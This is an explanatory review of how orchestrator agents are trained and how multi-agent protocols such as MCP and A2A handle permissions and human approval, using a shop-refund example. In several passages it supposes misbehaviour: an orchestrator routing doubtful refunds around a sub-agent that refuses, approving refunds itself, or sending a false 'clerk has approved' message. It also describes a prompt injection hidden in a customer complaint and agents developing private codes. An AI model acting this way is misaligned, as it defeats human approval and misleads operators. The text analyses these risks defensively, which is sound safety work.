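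Two later methods come closer to training an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The orchestrator in E3-Orch can end a task, but its training rewards the intermediate goals it sets and the plans it makes, and does not explicitly reward the decision to stop. Porchestra has one action for stopping a sub-agent and another for finishing the whole task. Part of its training makes every decision in a run, including the decision to finish, more likely in proportion to the run's final reward.

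Porchestra therefore does train the orchestrator to decide when to stop, but only crudely. The final reward measures success but not the resources used, so an orchestrator that finishes after three needless checks gets the same reward as one that finishes promptly. If a failed run scores zero, it adds nothing to this part of the update, so finishing too early isn't directly discouraged.

### Which agents to train

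The simplest arrangement freezes the sub-agents' weights and trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are then a fixed part of the orchestrator's environment, like the payment system. Zhang describes this as the cheapest and most common choice. But the sub-agents never improve. If the policy agent misreads the returns policy, the orchestrator can learn to avoid using that agent or to check its work, but can't stop it from misreading the policy.

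Developers can instead train selected agents in turns. One method in the survey alternates between training the agent that plans and the agent that carries out the plan, keeping one fixed while the other learns.

Training all the agents together can improve every part of the system, but each agent then has to adapt to others that are also changing. For example, the orchestrator may learn to avoid the policy agent because of early mistakes that the agent no longer makes.

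The paper introducing the Dr. MAS method found that ordinary GRPO becomes unstable with several agents unless it normalises each agent's scores separately. Suppose the orchestrator calls a specialist only in attempts that have already gone badly, which succeed 30% of the time, compared with 70% for attempts overall. If scores are normalised across all attempts, the specialist's advantage averages about −0.87, so training discourages most of what it does, even if nobody could have done better. Normalising the specialist's scores separately brings its average advantage to zero.

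Freezing the sub-agents also preserves any safety training they have, but that training may become less effective if the orchestrator learns to avoid sub-agents that refuse. For example, if one sub-agent declines doubtful refunds and another issues them, an orchestrator rewarded for settling complaints can learn to send doubtful refunds to the second. This is an inference from how agents trained to maximise reward adapt to checks that block their actions, and none of the orchestrator experiments described below tests it.

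### Dividing the credit

A single score for the whole team doesn't show which agent earned it. One way to find out is to compare the team's score $R$ with the score it would have had without agent $i$:

$$\text{credit}_i = R(\text{team})-R(\text{team without } i)$$

If the team scores 1.0 with the policy agent and 0.6 without it, the policy agent's credit is 0.4.

The credit for delegating a policy check depends on the alternative it is compared with, because each alternative could give a different score. The orchestrator might instead check the policy itself, use a cheaper agent or skip the check.

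Overlapping work also distorts the result. Suppose two agents both check the returns policy, and the team scores 1.0 with either or both but 0.6 with neither. Removing either one changes nothing, so each gets zero credit, although together they add 0.4. If the team instead scores 1.0 only with both agents and 0.6 otherwise, removing either lowers the score by 0.4, so the credits add up to 0.8 instead of 0.4.

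The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, avoids both results by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. In the first case, whichever agent joins first adds the full 0.4. In the second case, whichever joins last does. Each agent therefore averages 0.2 in both cases, and the credits add up to the 0.4 that the pair contributed.

Calculating the Shapley value exactly takes many runs. Five agents give 32 possible teams to test, and each needs repeated runs because the agents don't behave identically every time. If a team succeeds 60% of the time, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Testing only a sample of the teams reduces the number of runs. The Shapley value also assumes a fixed set of agents, whereas an orchestrator creates agents as it works. Zhang lists assigning credit in such changing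 teams as an open problem.

### The alternative that nobody tried

Crediting the orchestrator for creating a sub-agent is harder still. The value of that decision is the difference

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid G,\text{create}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid G,\text{don't create}]$$

where $G$ is everything that happened up to that point. A trace contains only one of the two outcomes.

Suppose the shop's orchestrator always creates a policy agent for complaints above 100 dollars and never for smaller ones. The traces show 80% success with the agent and 95% without it. The lower rate doesn't mean that the agent does harm, because large complaints may be harder. Without the agent, large complaints might succeed 60% of the time, in which case it raises their success rate by 20 percentage points, or 85% of the time, in which case it lowers the rate by 5. The traces fit both possibilities, and collecting more wouldn't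 help, because this orchestrator never handles a large complaint without the agent.

The shop could learn whether the policy agent helps with large complaints by leaving it out for a random tenth of them. Reinforcement learning makes a similar comparison when the orchestrator calls an agent in some cases and skips it in other, similar ones. Once the orchestrator nearly always makes the same choice, that comparison is lost. The shop has the same problem when clerks review only large refunds.

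Another option is to train a model to predict the outcome of a choice missing from the data. This assumes that the model's predictions hold for cases nobody tried.

### The three parts of Kimi's reward

Zhang calls Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), presents Agent Swarm, which divides a complex task into different parts and runs them at the same time. Despite the name, an orchestrator directs it. Kimi gives the maximum as 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The training method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), updates only the orchestrator, using this reward:

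$$r=r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the final result. An orchestrator trained on this term alone can fall into *serial collapse*, doing everything one step at a time although it could delegate. It is especially prone to this early in training, when its delegation is badly planned and scores worse than working alone.

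The second term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, encourages parallel work, but descriptions of it differ. Prompting Guide, a tutorial site, describes it as a reward for creating sub-agents that run at the same time. Zhang describes it as a reward for being faster than a serial run, and that reward is harder to earn without doing useful work.

The third term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, discourages the orchestrator from creating sub-agents just to collect the parallel bonus. It depends on whether sub-agents reach the end of their work or, according to the tutorial, complete their assigned subtasks.

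The next table shows how the terms interact, using invented weights of 0.2, all-or-nothing bonuses, and the tutorial's interpretation of $r_{\text{parallel}}$.

| Attempt | Reward early in training | Reward once both weights are zero |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator works alone and succeeds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Three useful sub-agents help, and the task succeeds | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Ten sub-agents never finish, and the orchestrator succeeds alone | 1.2 | 1.0 |
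| Ten sub-agents finish trivial jobs, and the orchestrator succeeds alone | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Three useful sub-agents help, but the task fails | 0.4 | 0 |

The finish term distinguishes abandoned sub-agents from useful ones, but trivial jobs can still earn the full bonus. PARL therefore reduces both weights to zero during training. The bonuses get the orchestrator to try delegation. Once they are gone, the reward depends on success at the task, and delegation raises it only where it improves results, so an orchestrator may return to working alone. Zhang suggests that reducing the weights gradually helps to prevent this.

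PARL also measures the length of a run in *critical steps*, the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence. Suppose the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three sub-agents working in parallel take 10, 4 and 4. The total is 20 steps, but only 12 are critical. Moving three steps from the slowest sub-agent to one of the others reduces the critical steps to 9, while adding an idle sub-agent leaves the number unchanged.

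The public material doesn't say enough about PARL's data or algorithm, or about experiments that remove one term at a time, to show which parts of the method matter. Independent researchers would also struggle to repeat it, because a group of eight attempts at the maximum length of 1,500 steps would take 12,000 steps. Most of the academic methods in Zhang's collection use traces of 10 to 100 steps.

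### Comparing decisions from the same starting point

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the problem of the missing alternative. Its orchestrator works towards one *milestone*, or intermediate goal, at a time. For each milestone, it writes a plan that divides the work into subtasks, assigns them to sub-agents and records which subtasks depend on others. Independent subtasks run in parallel, and the results inform the next milestone.

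During training, the system returns to a milestone or plan in a finished run, keeps everything that came before it, samples a new decision, and runs the rest of the task again. When handling a shop refund, for example, one branch might check the policy before calculating the refund, while another does both at once. Because the branches share the same history, any difference between them must come from the new decision, later decisions or chance.

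Each decision receives three rewards. The performance reward is the probability that a decision with $k$ successes in $n$ continuations has a higher true success rate than one with no successes in $n$, assuming that all rates are equally likely beforehand. The reward is 0.50 for no successes in four, 0.83 for one success in one, 0.92 for two in four and 0.996 for four in four.

This rule accounts for the amount of evidence, but it oddly gives more to a decision that succeeds in two of four attempts than to one that succeeds in its only attempt. The first decision has a lower success rate, but its two successes are stronger evidence that it can succeed at all. Even so, replacing the rule with the plain success rate lowered performance by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points.

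The reward for using fewer tokens compares a decision with others made from the same starting point. If one plan leads to the use of 6,000 tokens and another to 10,000, the first scores +1 and the second −1. The third reward is 1 if the decision has the right format and the system can carry it out, and 0 otherwise. The method normalises each reward separately before adding them, so that one with a large spread doesn't outweigh the others.

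The orchestrator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the sub-agents stayed frozen. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and GAIA, which requires research with tools.

| Sub-agents' model and benchmark | Best single agent | Best other orchestrator | E3-Orch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 42.7% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GAIA | 4.5% | 17.2% | 20.5% |
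| GPT-5-mini, ALFWorld | 88.3% | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, GAIA | 30.6% | 43.1% | 45.7% |

On each of the seven benchmarks, E3-Orch beat the best competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 points. The trained competitors used the same base model and training settings as E3-Orch, so comparing it with them is a reasonable comparison of methods. The single agents had no such training, while E3-Orch trained on about 7,000 problems, including ALFWorld tasks, so its lead over them reflects both its hierarchy and its training.

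Liu and colleagues also report 1.16 to 1.59 times as much task performance per token as the best baseline. This measure counts the sub-agents' output, weighted by price, but not the orchestrator's tokens, so it doesn't reflect the total cost to an operator who pays for both.

Without the cost reward, token use rose by between 24% and 82%, while performance fell by between 0.7 and 1.7 points. The orchestrator also learned to choose between cheap and expensive sub-agents. On mathematics problems, the cheaper sub-agent's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% during training, while on ALFWorld it fell from 55% to 32%.

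The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A simulated shop can do this, but an email to a real customer can't be undone. The method also takes its alternatives from the current policy, so it never tests a decision that the policy doesn't propose.

### Sub-agents that ask for changes

Most orchestrators receive reports from a sub-agent only when it finishes or fails. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Porchestra, in which a sub-agent can pause at any point to request a different goal, more information, another tool or a larger budget. It sends evidence for the request and a summary of its progress. The orchestrator can then change or end the assignment. A sub-agent that continues keeps its memory of the work so far.

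The argument for letting sub-agents send requests to the orchestrator while they work is that it can then correct problems sooner. Suppose a sub-agent needs 30 uninterrupted steps, and the orchestrator can correct a wrong assignment with little effort only within three steps of the problem appearing. If the problem is equally likely to appear at any step, an orchestrator that waits until the sub-agent finishes will be in time in at most 10% of cases. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues randomly removed a sub-agent's tools. With requests from sub-agents, the system recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps.

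The requests also provide training data. If the email agent asks for the refund amount, the orchestrator may have written a poor assignment. A model reads the exchange and judges whether the assignment was the cause, which it wouldn't be if the customer had since changed their request. If the assignment was the cause, the model writes a hint, such as "include the confirmed amount".

The training then compares the orchestrator's choices with and without the hint. If the orchestrator would include the amount 20% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, training moves the 20% towards 80%. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's probabilities, but here the teacher is the same model with the hint. The method, called OPOD, also uses the reward for the whole task.

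Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B as the orchestrator and tested it on GAIA and on GAIA2, where the situation changes while the agent works.

| Training of the orchestrator | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Imitating expert runs | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Imitation, then OPOD | 77.9% | 49.2% |
| The same without hints | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| The same without the task reward | 75.8% | 46.1% |

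Imitation training accounts for most of Porchestra's gain on GAIA2, and hints and final rewards each add about three points. Before training, Porchestra and AOrchestra, a system that adjusts assignments only after a sub-agent finishes, both scored 29.7%. After the same imitation training, Porchestra scored 43.8% and AOrchestra 39.1%, so revising assignments while sub-agents are still working seems to help only an orchestrator trained to do it.

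The system can also save money. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash doing the sub-agents' work, Porchestra's API cost per GAIA2 task was 36% lower than that of ReAct, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and 31% lower than that of Orchestra-o1, another orchestrated system. Porchestra's sub-agents carry shorter histories and fewer tool descriptions, so the models have less text to process.

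The hints depend on the model correctly identifying which agent was at fault. That model and the orchestrator share a base model, so they may miss the same errors. Whether a sub-agent should get another tool it requests is also a question of permissions.

### A verifier that selects the lessons

An orchestrator can also learn without reinforcement learning. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, which was built to turn plain-language instructions into formal plans. One program searches for a plan and another, the *verifier*, checks that it reaches the stated goal. When this fails, the orchestrator chooses one of 21 agents, such as one that fixes syntax or one that reorders the plan's actions.

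Mangannavar and colleagues first used GPT-5-mini as the orchestrator and kept only the runs that ended in a valid plan. They expanded about 200 of these runs into about 5,000 by rewording the instructions and renaming objects, then used another model to filter the results. They trained a small model on the remaining runs to imitate GPT-5-mini's choices. Fixed rules handle three easy cases, including stopping once the plan is valid.

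HALO matched or exceeded GPT-5-mini's success rate across 11 kinds of planning problem and came within three percentage points of Gemini 3 Flash. Its orchestration cost 0.4 cents per task, compared with 18 cents for GPT-5-mini. The repair agents that use language models still cost money, but the number of model calls per task fell by 40% to 50%.

Mangannavar and colleagues go too far in describing the decisions in accepted runs as demonstrably correct. A run can include a useless or harmful repair and still end in a valid plan because a later agent fixed the damage, just as the shop's agent can pay the right refund without opening the order. The later filtering may remove some of these steps.

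The verifier checks the plan against a formal version of the task that the agents wrote. If that version leaves out the customer's deadline, a plan that misses the deadline can still pass. The same verifier selects the training runs and determines when the deployed system stops, so such a gap would affect both training and deployment. A person comparing the plan with the original request would provide a more independent check.

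### Does hierarchy make credit easier to assign?

Zhang, Geng and colleagues are partly right that hierarchy helps with credit assignment. A hierarchy produces identifiable decisions, such as a plan or an assignment, and the new methods attach rewards to them, but we can identify a decision without knowing its value.

E3-Orch provides the best evidence for this distinction. When Liu and colleagues kept the hierarchy but replaced the branching runs with ordinary independent ones, average performance fell from 52.3% to 48.8% in mathematics, from 66.5% to 62.3% in the simulated environments and from 14.2% to 10.0% in research tasks. The difference therefore came from comparing alternatives with a shared history. Porchestra's hints similarly added information that the final score didn't contain.

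These experiments measure whether the trained system performs better, which is indirect evidence about whether the method assigns credit correctly. None of them checks the assigned credits against known contributions. A researcher could do that in a small simulated shop by testing every possible team to find the true contributions, then comparing them with the method's estimates.

Delegation also creates problems that don't arise with a single agent. When all the agents share one reward, a sub-agent that contributes almost nothing receives the same credit as the others. The orchestrator may also send nearly all the work to one slightly better agent and so stop learning what the others can do. Zhang reports both problems but no general remedy for the second.

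### When a team does worse than one agent

Testing the reliability claim requires a comparison with a good single agent, which Feng and colleagues provide. In their main experiment, however, every orchestrated system used Gemini 3 Flash as its orchestrator, even when DeepSeek models did the other work, while a single agent on a DeepSeek model had no help from Gemini. The fairest comparison is therefore the one in which Gemini did all the work.

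| System | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (single agent) | 69.1% | 46.9% |
| Mini-SWE (single agent) | 75.2% | 29.7% |
| AutoAgents (team set up in advance) | 57.6% | 18.8% |
| Skill-MAS (team set up in advance) | 65.5% | 26.6% |
| MAS² (reorganises after certain errors) | 61.2% | 38.6% |
| Orchestra-o1 (adjusts between sub-agents) | 72.1% | 43.8% |
| AOrchestra (adjusts between sub-agents) | 76.4% | 39.8% |
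| Porchestra (adjusts during a sub-agent's work) | 78.2% | 53.9% |

On GAIA2, five of the six orchestrated systems did worse than ReAct. The two that set up the team in advance did worst, probably because the task changes halfway through. Porchestra beat ReAct by seven points, but the percentages imply a test of 128 tasks, so its lead was about nine tasks and could be partly luck. On GAIA, it beat the better single agent by three points.

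Dividing a task among agents can make success less likely unless the orchestrator checks their work. If an orchestrator divides the task, three sub-agents each do a part, and the orchestrator combines the results, there are five steps that can fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the team succeeds in 77% of cases. A single agent that succeeds in 80% would be better and probably cheaper. If the orchestrator catches 80% of the sub-agents' errors and has the work redone once, the team's success rate rises to about 87%.

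*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving them the same tools and token budgets. In the December 2025 version, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at once. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

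That threshold doesn't always hold. With GPT-5-mini, a single agent already solved 88.3% of ALFWorld tasks, and E3-Orch raised this to 95.1%. The teams in the study by Kim and colleagues followed prompts and had no training in coordination, whereas E3-Orch had trained on tasks of the same kind.

In the same study, independent agents that never checked each other's work multiplied errors by 17.2 compared with a single agent. A central coordinator reduced this to 4.4, so the team still made more errors than one agent working alone.

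Central control also creates a shared point of failure. If the shop's orchestrator misreads $40 as $400 and puts that figure in every assignment, the policy agent may approve $400, the payment agent request it and the email agent confirm it. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because all three relied on the same mistake. A check that reads the original order would catch the mistake, which a fourth agent with the same assignment would probably miss.

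*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: poor specification and design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Agents withheld information that others needed, ignored what others told them, or stopped before the task was complete. Some of these failures can happen in a single agent, but withholding information and ignoring messages happen only between agents.

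More capable sub-agents wouldn't necessarily fix such problems. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents often ignored evidence of an error. Giving an orchestrator more reports doesn't help if it ignores the evidence in them. It has to treat a contradiction as a reason to reopen work that a sub-agent has marked as finished, and a reward for finished subtasks, like the one in PARL's early training, gives it no incentive to do so.

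## Messages, permissions and approvals between agents

When an orchestrator delegates part of a refund task to a sub-agent, it sends the assignment as a message, and the sub-agent sends its questions and report the same way. A communication protocol specifies which fields these messages contain, how the two programs identify each other, and which states a task can be in. It doesn't establish whether a message is true or whether the sender is authorized to make its request, so a valid message can still contain the wrong refund amount.

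### Agents and their tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools. A program called a *server* offers the tools, such as the payment system's refund tool, and a *client* in the agent's harness calls them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project published the current version in July. The server no longer has to store information from earlier requests, because each request gives the tool's name, the arguments and the protocol version.

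If the payment server needs to connect several calls, it issues a handle, such as a case number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The project found that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the handle and use it with other tools. But a model can miscopy or reveal a handle, so the server should check that the handle belongs to whoever presents it.

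According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients and servers should identify themselves in every exchange. A self-reported name is weak evidence of identity, since any program can call itself "shop-agent 1.0". Proof requires a credential, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. When a web server uses it, the client presents an access token from an authorization server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires the receiving server to check that the token was meant for it, so a token for the order database won't work at the payment server.

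A tool call returns either a complete result or a notice that the server needs more input. For longer jobs, an optional extension gives the client a task handle for checking progress.

### Agents and other agents

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. It lets one agent hand work to another on a remote server (Bhagwat, 2026, *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*). The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A's four main objects. An *Agent Card* is a file listing what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A *task* has a number, a state and a history. *Messages* carry text, files, links or structured data, and *artifacts* are the results, such as a refund receipt.

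A task starts as submitted and moves to working. It can pause if the agent doing it needs an answer or another credential, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The calling agent sees these states but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. If the shop's orchestrator asks a courier's agent to find a lost parcel, it may learn that the task is "working" but not whether the courier's agent has contacted the depot.

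The abbreviation ACP refers to at least three protocols. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists one from IBM and another from AgentUnion, and the Agent Client Protocol, which lets agents ask users questions, has the same initials. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in 2025. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) began as a separate open-source project for agents that meet on the open internet. It gives each agent a *decentralised identifier*, an address that leads to the agent's public cryptographic keys, so the agent can prove its identity to another agent without an account at that agent's company.

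MCP and A2A remain separate specifications, though both now belong to the Linux Foundation. Anthropic donated MCP to the foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (Model Context Protocol, *21 posts tagged mcp*), and Google donated A2A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most production systems use both.

A2A and MCP have changed a good deal, although Zhang and colleagues credit fixed protocols with stability. A2A moved the standard address of its Agent Card three months after release, and version 1.0 renamed its methods and task states. MCP's July version removed sessions and the opening handshake, although the project now promises at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The harness can hide most such changes from the policy, which only writes tool calls that the harness turns into protocol messages. On predictability, *Empirical Comparison of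 Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) found no earlier study that compared MCP and A2A in controlled experiments.

### Permission for one refund

Suppose a customer asks for a $900 refund on a broken espresso machine. The orchestrator sends the job to a payment agent through A2A, and the payment agent calls the refund tool through MCP. The payment agent needs fewer permissions than the orchestrator, and the refund tool needs fewer still.

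| Who receives permission | What it needs | What it should be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | This customer's orders, and refunds of up to 1,000 dollars | Open other customers' orders |
| Payment agent | One refund of up to 900 dollars on order 1182, within a day | Refund any other order |
| Refund call | Exactly 900 dollars to the original card, after approval | Pay twice or use another card |

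If the sender holds the permissions $P_n$ and the next step needs $N_{n+1}$, the receiver should get only what appears in both:

$$P_{n+1}=P_n\cap N_{n+1}$$

No agent can then pass on a right it doesn't have. If a planted instruction leads the payment agent to request a refund for order 1183 as well, the payment server rejects the request.

Neither MCP nor A2A works out this intersection. MCP's token check stops a token for one server from working at another, but a token for the payment server may still cover every refund in the shop. To limit the refund to order 1182, either the shop's authorization server has to issue a token for that order alone, or the payment server has to look up the limit itself. An early version of A2A, published by Google, required the receiving agent to authenticate every request. Authentication confirms that the orchestrator sent the task, but not that the shop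 allows the orchestrator to request this refund.

Giving every agent the orchestrator's token is easier but much more dangerous. The payment agent could then do whatever the orchestrator could, much as Kiro at AWS had its operator's permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids a related shortcut, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and passes it on. Its *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that this can bypass controls such as rate limits, and that the server may no longer be able to tell its clients apart.

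### How an approval travels back up

The shop requires a clerk to approve refunds above 500 dollars. With both protocols in use, the request could travel like this:

1. The payment server receives the refund call and, instead of paying, returns a notice that it needs input, with a question attached.
2. The payment agent has no user of its own, so its harness pauses the A2A task and passes the question to the orchestrator's harness.
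3. The orchestrator's harness shows the question to the clerk.
4. The answer goes back down, and the MCP client repeats the original call with the answer attached.

Servers may now ask such questions only while handling a client's request. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains, every question therefore traces back to something the user or an agent started.

The client supplies the answer to an approval request, and the message format doesn't show whether a clerk or a language model wrote "approved". Training an orchestrator only to finish tasks would reward it for approving refunds itself. The harness should therefore send approval requests to the clerk without passing them through the models. A separate approval service could sign the clerk's decision together with the order number, amount, card and expiry time, and the payment server could accept the signature for that call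 only.

Agents that relay an approval request may also reword it in a way that hides what is being approved. After passing through two language models, "Refund 900 dollars to a new card?" may reach the clerk as "Can we settle the espresso complaint?" The harness should pass along the payment server's original question and the exact arguments of the call. The Agent Client Protocol requires the software that shows a question to identify the agent asking it and to offer clear ways to decline and cancel. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the screen design to developers.

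Step 4 can also pay the customer twice, because the repeated call is a retry. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* cites guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. A double payment can also follow a lost connection, when the client must send the request again under a new request number. The payment server can't use that number to recognise the duplicate, so it needs an idempotency key that stays the same for the approved refund.

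VIPS's *A2A Task Handoff* notes that A2A allows for tasks that last hours or days. Another clerk may refund the same customer by telephone while the first is still deciding, so the payment server should check the order again after the approval arrives.

### What the harness has to add

A protocol cannot make software follow its rules. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project acknowledged in its previous specification that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and asked developers to build consent and access controls into their applications.

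| Need | What the protocols provide | What the operator must add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, Agent Cards and ways to present credentials | A list of agents and servers to trust |
| Permission | Tokens that work at one server only (MCP) | Limits on the order, amount and time |
| Approval | A way to pause and ask | The exact call on the screen, and proof that a person answered |
| A single payment | A number for each request | An idempotency key |
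| A record | Standard fields for trace numbers (MCP) | The log, and protection against later changes |

The protocols can make some of these checks easier. MCP requests over the web now carry the tool's name outside the message body, so a gate can hold back every refund call without reading the body. To stop only refunds above 500 dollars, the gate also needs the amount, which the tool's developers can choose to copy outside the body too. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an orchestration layer that validates the exchanges between A2A agents. Agents can exchange A2A messages without this layer, so an operator who wants it has to build it.

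To establish who was responsible for a wrong refund, an auditor needs a log of each command and its approval, the customer's original message, every assignment with the permission that came with it, and the versions of the models and rules that were running. A shared trace number links these entries, and MCP now has conventions for passing it between programs. The MCP project has deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and recommends general monitoring tools instead.

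Suppose the order record lists 90 dollars, but the orchestrator assigns a payment of 900 and the payment agent pays it. The log shows that the error occurred before the payment agent received the task. Each agent also needs its own credential, because a shared one shows only that some agent in the shop made the call. When an agent belongs to a courier, the shop can record only the messages exchanged with it, so the courier has to keep a log too.

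### When a valid message isn't trustworthy

Suppose the espresso machine's owner adds a paragraph to a complaint instructing the agent to refund 1,000 dollars. The sub-agent that reads complaints summarises it as "The customer is entitled to 1,000 dollars" and sends this to the orchestrator. The message has the right format, and its sender has valid credentials. A filter that looks for known attack phrases would find none, and nothing in the message shows that the claim came from the customer.

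It helps to have the sub-agent report the order number, the amount claimed and the source of the claim in separate fields. A field that accepts only a number can't hold an instruction, but the number could still be wrong, so the payment server has to compare the amount with the order record.

Descriptions of tools and agents need the same caution. MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the project treats these labels as hints. If a badly written or malicious server labels a refund tool as read-only, a gate that relies on the label may skip the approval. An Agent Card is likewise the agent's own description of what it can do.

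StepGuard and SafeEvolve's written skills both sharply reduced the success rate of attacks, but the tests had a single agent read the hostile text directly. They don't show how well the defences work when an agent receives that text rewritten by another agent it trusts.

A larger team also gives attackers more chances. If five agents each read text from outsiders, and an attack on each one independently has a 5% chance of success, the average rate with StepGuard, then the chance that at least one attack succeeds is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. That is roughly the rate for one agent without any guard. The harm still depends on which agent is compromised, since an agent that can't issue refunds can do less damage.

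### Learning what to say

So far, developers have chosen the format of the messages. In *learned communication*, agents work out during training what to send and what it means. Early systems used small neural networks that exchanged lists of numbers. As *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains, a method called DIAL makes the channel differentiable, so that the receiver's mistakes can correct the sender:

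$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

$L$ is the receiver's error, $m$ is the message and $\theta$ is the sender's weights. Suppose an order agent sends a number between 0 and 1, and the payment agent is more likely to pay when the number is higher. If a payment is wrong, a higher number would have made the error larger, so training adjusts the order agent to send a lower number in similar cases. The number comes to mean something like "this claim is genuine", although nobody specified that meaning.

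Language models usually send each other words, and gradients can't pass back through the choice of a word. GRPO instead makes every word in a successful attempt more likely, including the words in messages between agents. These agents can learn to communicate within a fixed protocol, because an A2A message can carry free text. Zhang and colleagues contrast fixed protocols with learned channels but leave out this case, in which the message format stays the same and training changes the text.

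### Credit for a single message

GRPO's shared score is a poor guide to which message helped. In Zhang's collection, C3 is the only method that explicitly estimates credit for a message by considering what would have happened with another. In general, such an estimate keeps the history $h$ the same and compares the message $m$ with alternatives $m'$ that the sender might have written:

$$\text{credit}(m)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,m]-\mathbb{E}_{m'}\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,m']$$

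Suppose the orchestrator is equally likely to send any of three assignments. "Refund 40 dollars on order 1175" leads to success 90% of the time, "Refund the kettle" 60% and "Sort this out" 30%. The average is 60%, so the credits, measured relative to that average, are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Estimating these success rates with ten continuations per assignment takes 30 runs for one message, or 360 for a task with twelve messages.

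Porchestra did slightly worse when it was trained without the hints about poorly written assignments, which is some evidence that feedback on particular messages helps. E3-Orch's gain from comparing plans also suggests this, although a plan contains more than a message.

This kind of credit measures a message's effect on the reward, and a dishonest message can raise the reward too. If "The clerk has approved this" makes the payment agent more likely to pay, and the reward counts completed refunds, the message earns credit even when no clerk has seen the request. To prevent this, the reward calculation has to include a check of the approval record.

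### Do learned channels need stronger regularisation?

Zhang and colleagues write that learned channels "require stronger regularization to avoid emergent pathologies", but they cite no experiment. *Regularisation* here means adding a term to the training objective that discourages unwanted solutions. A common choice penalises the distance $D$ between the trained model's wording and the original model's:

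$$J=\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta D$$

Suppose two agents find a private code that raises their success rate from 90% to 92%, and using it increases $D$ by 0.5. With $\beta=0.02$, the added penalty is 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 gain in success rate, so the agents still benefit from the code. With $\beta=0.1$, the added penalty is 0.05, and they do better in ordinary English. A strong penalty can also discourage useful changes, such as always including the order number. It does little to prevent lies, because "I checked the order" is ordinary English whether or not it is true.

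*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gives arguments for both hand-designed and learned protocols. Hand-designed protocols are easier to interpret and reproduce, which helps people diagnose failures. But they can also produce *epistemic herding*, a harmful convergence of the agents' beliefs. The paper predicts that agents trained for success at the task would learn to avoid herding, though probably without revealing why.

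The guidelines on cybersecurity add that learned protocols make training more complex, and that attackers may intercept or forge messages. Attackers can also forge messages in a fixed format if the receiver doesn't authenticate the sender.

A test of the claim would train the same agents with a fixed format, with a free channel, and with a free channel under penalties of different strengths. It would measure how often they succeed, how well an outsider can interpret their messages, and how well they work with a partner they haven't trained with. Without such a comparison, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis about private codes and a weaker one about deception. The shop can combine both kinds of channel by keeping the amount, order number and approval in fixed fields that the payment server checks, and letting training shape the explanation around them.

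### What Gaia2 measures

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work through messages. The benchmark simulates a phone with twelve apps, including email, contacts and a calendar. In one part, a separate agent replaces each app's tools, and the main agent has to ask these app agents to look things up or make changes. The app agents start work only when asked, and then report back. In the standard test, the same model plays every role.

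The middle column below shows the average of the published scores for the five ordinary parts of the benchmark. The comparison is rough because the part with app agents uses a smaller set of 160 tasks.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, average | Tasks with app agents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0% | 20.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6% | 27.9% |
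| GPT-5, high reasoning | 48.2% | 17.9% |

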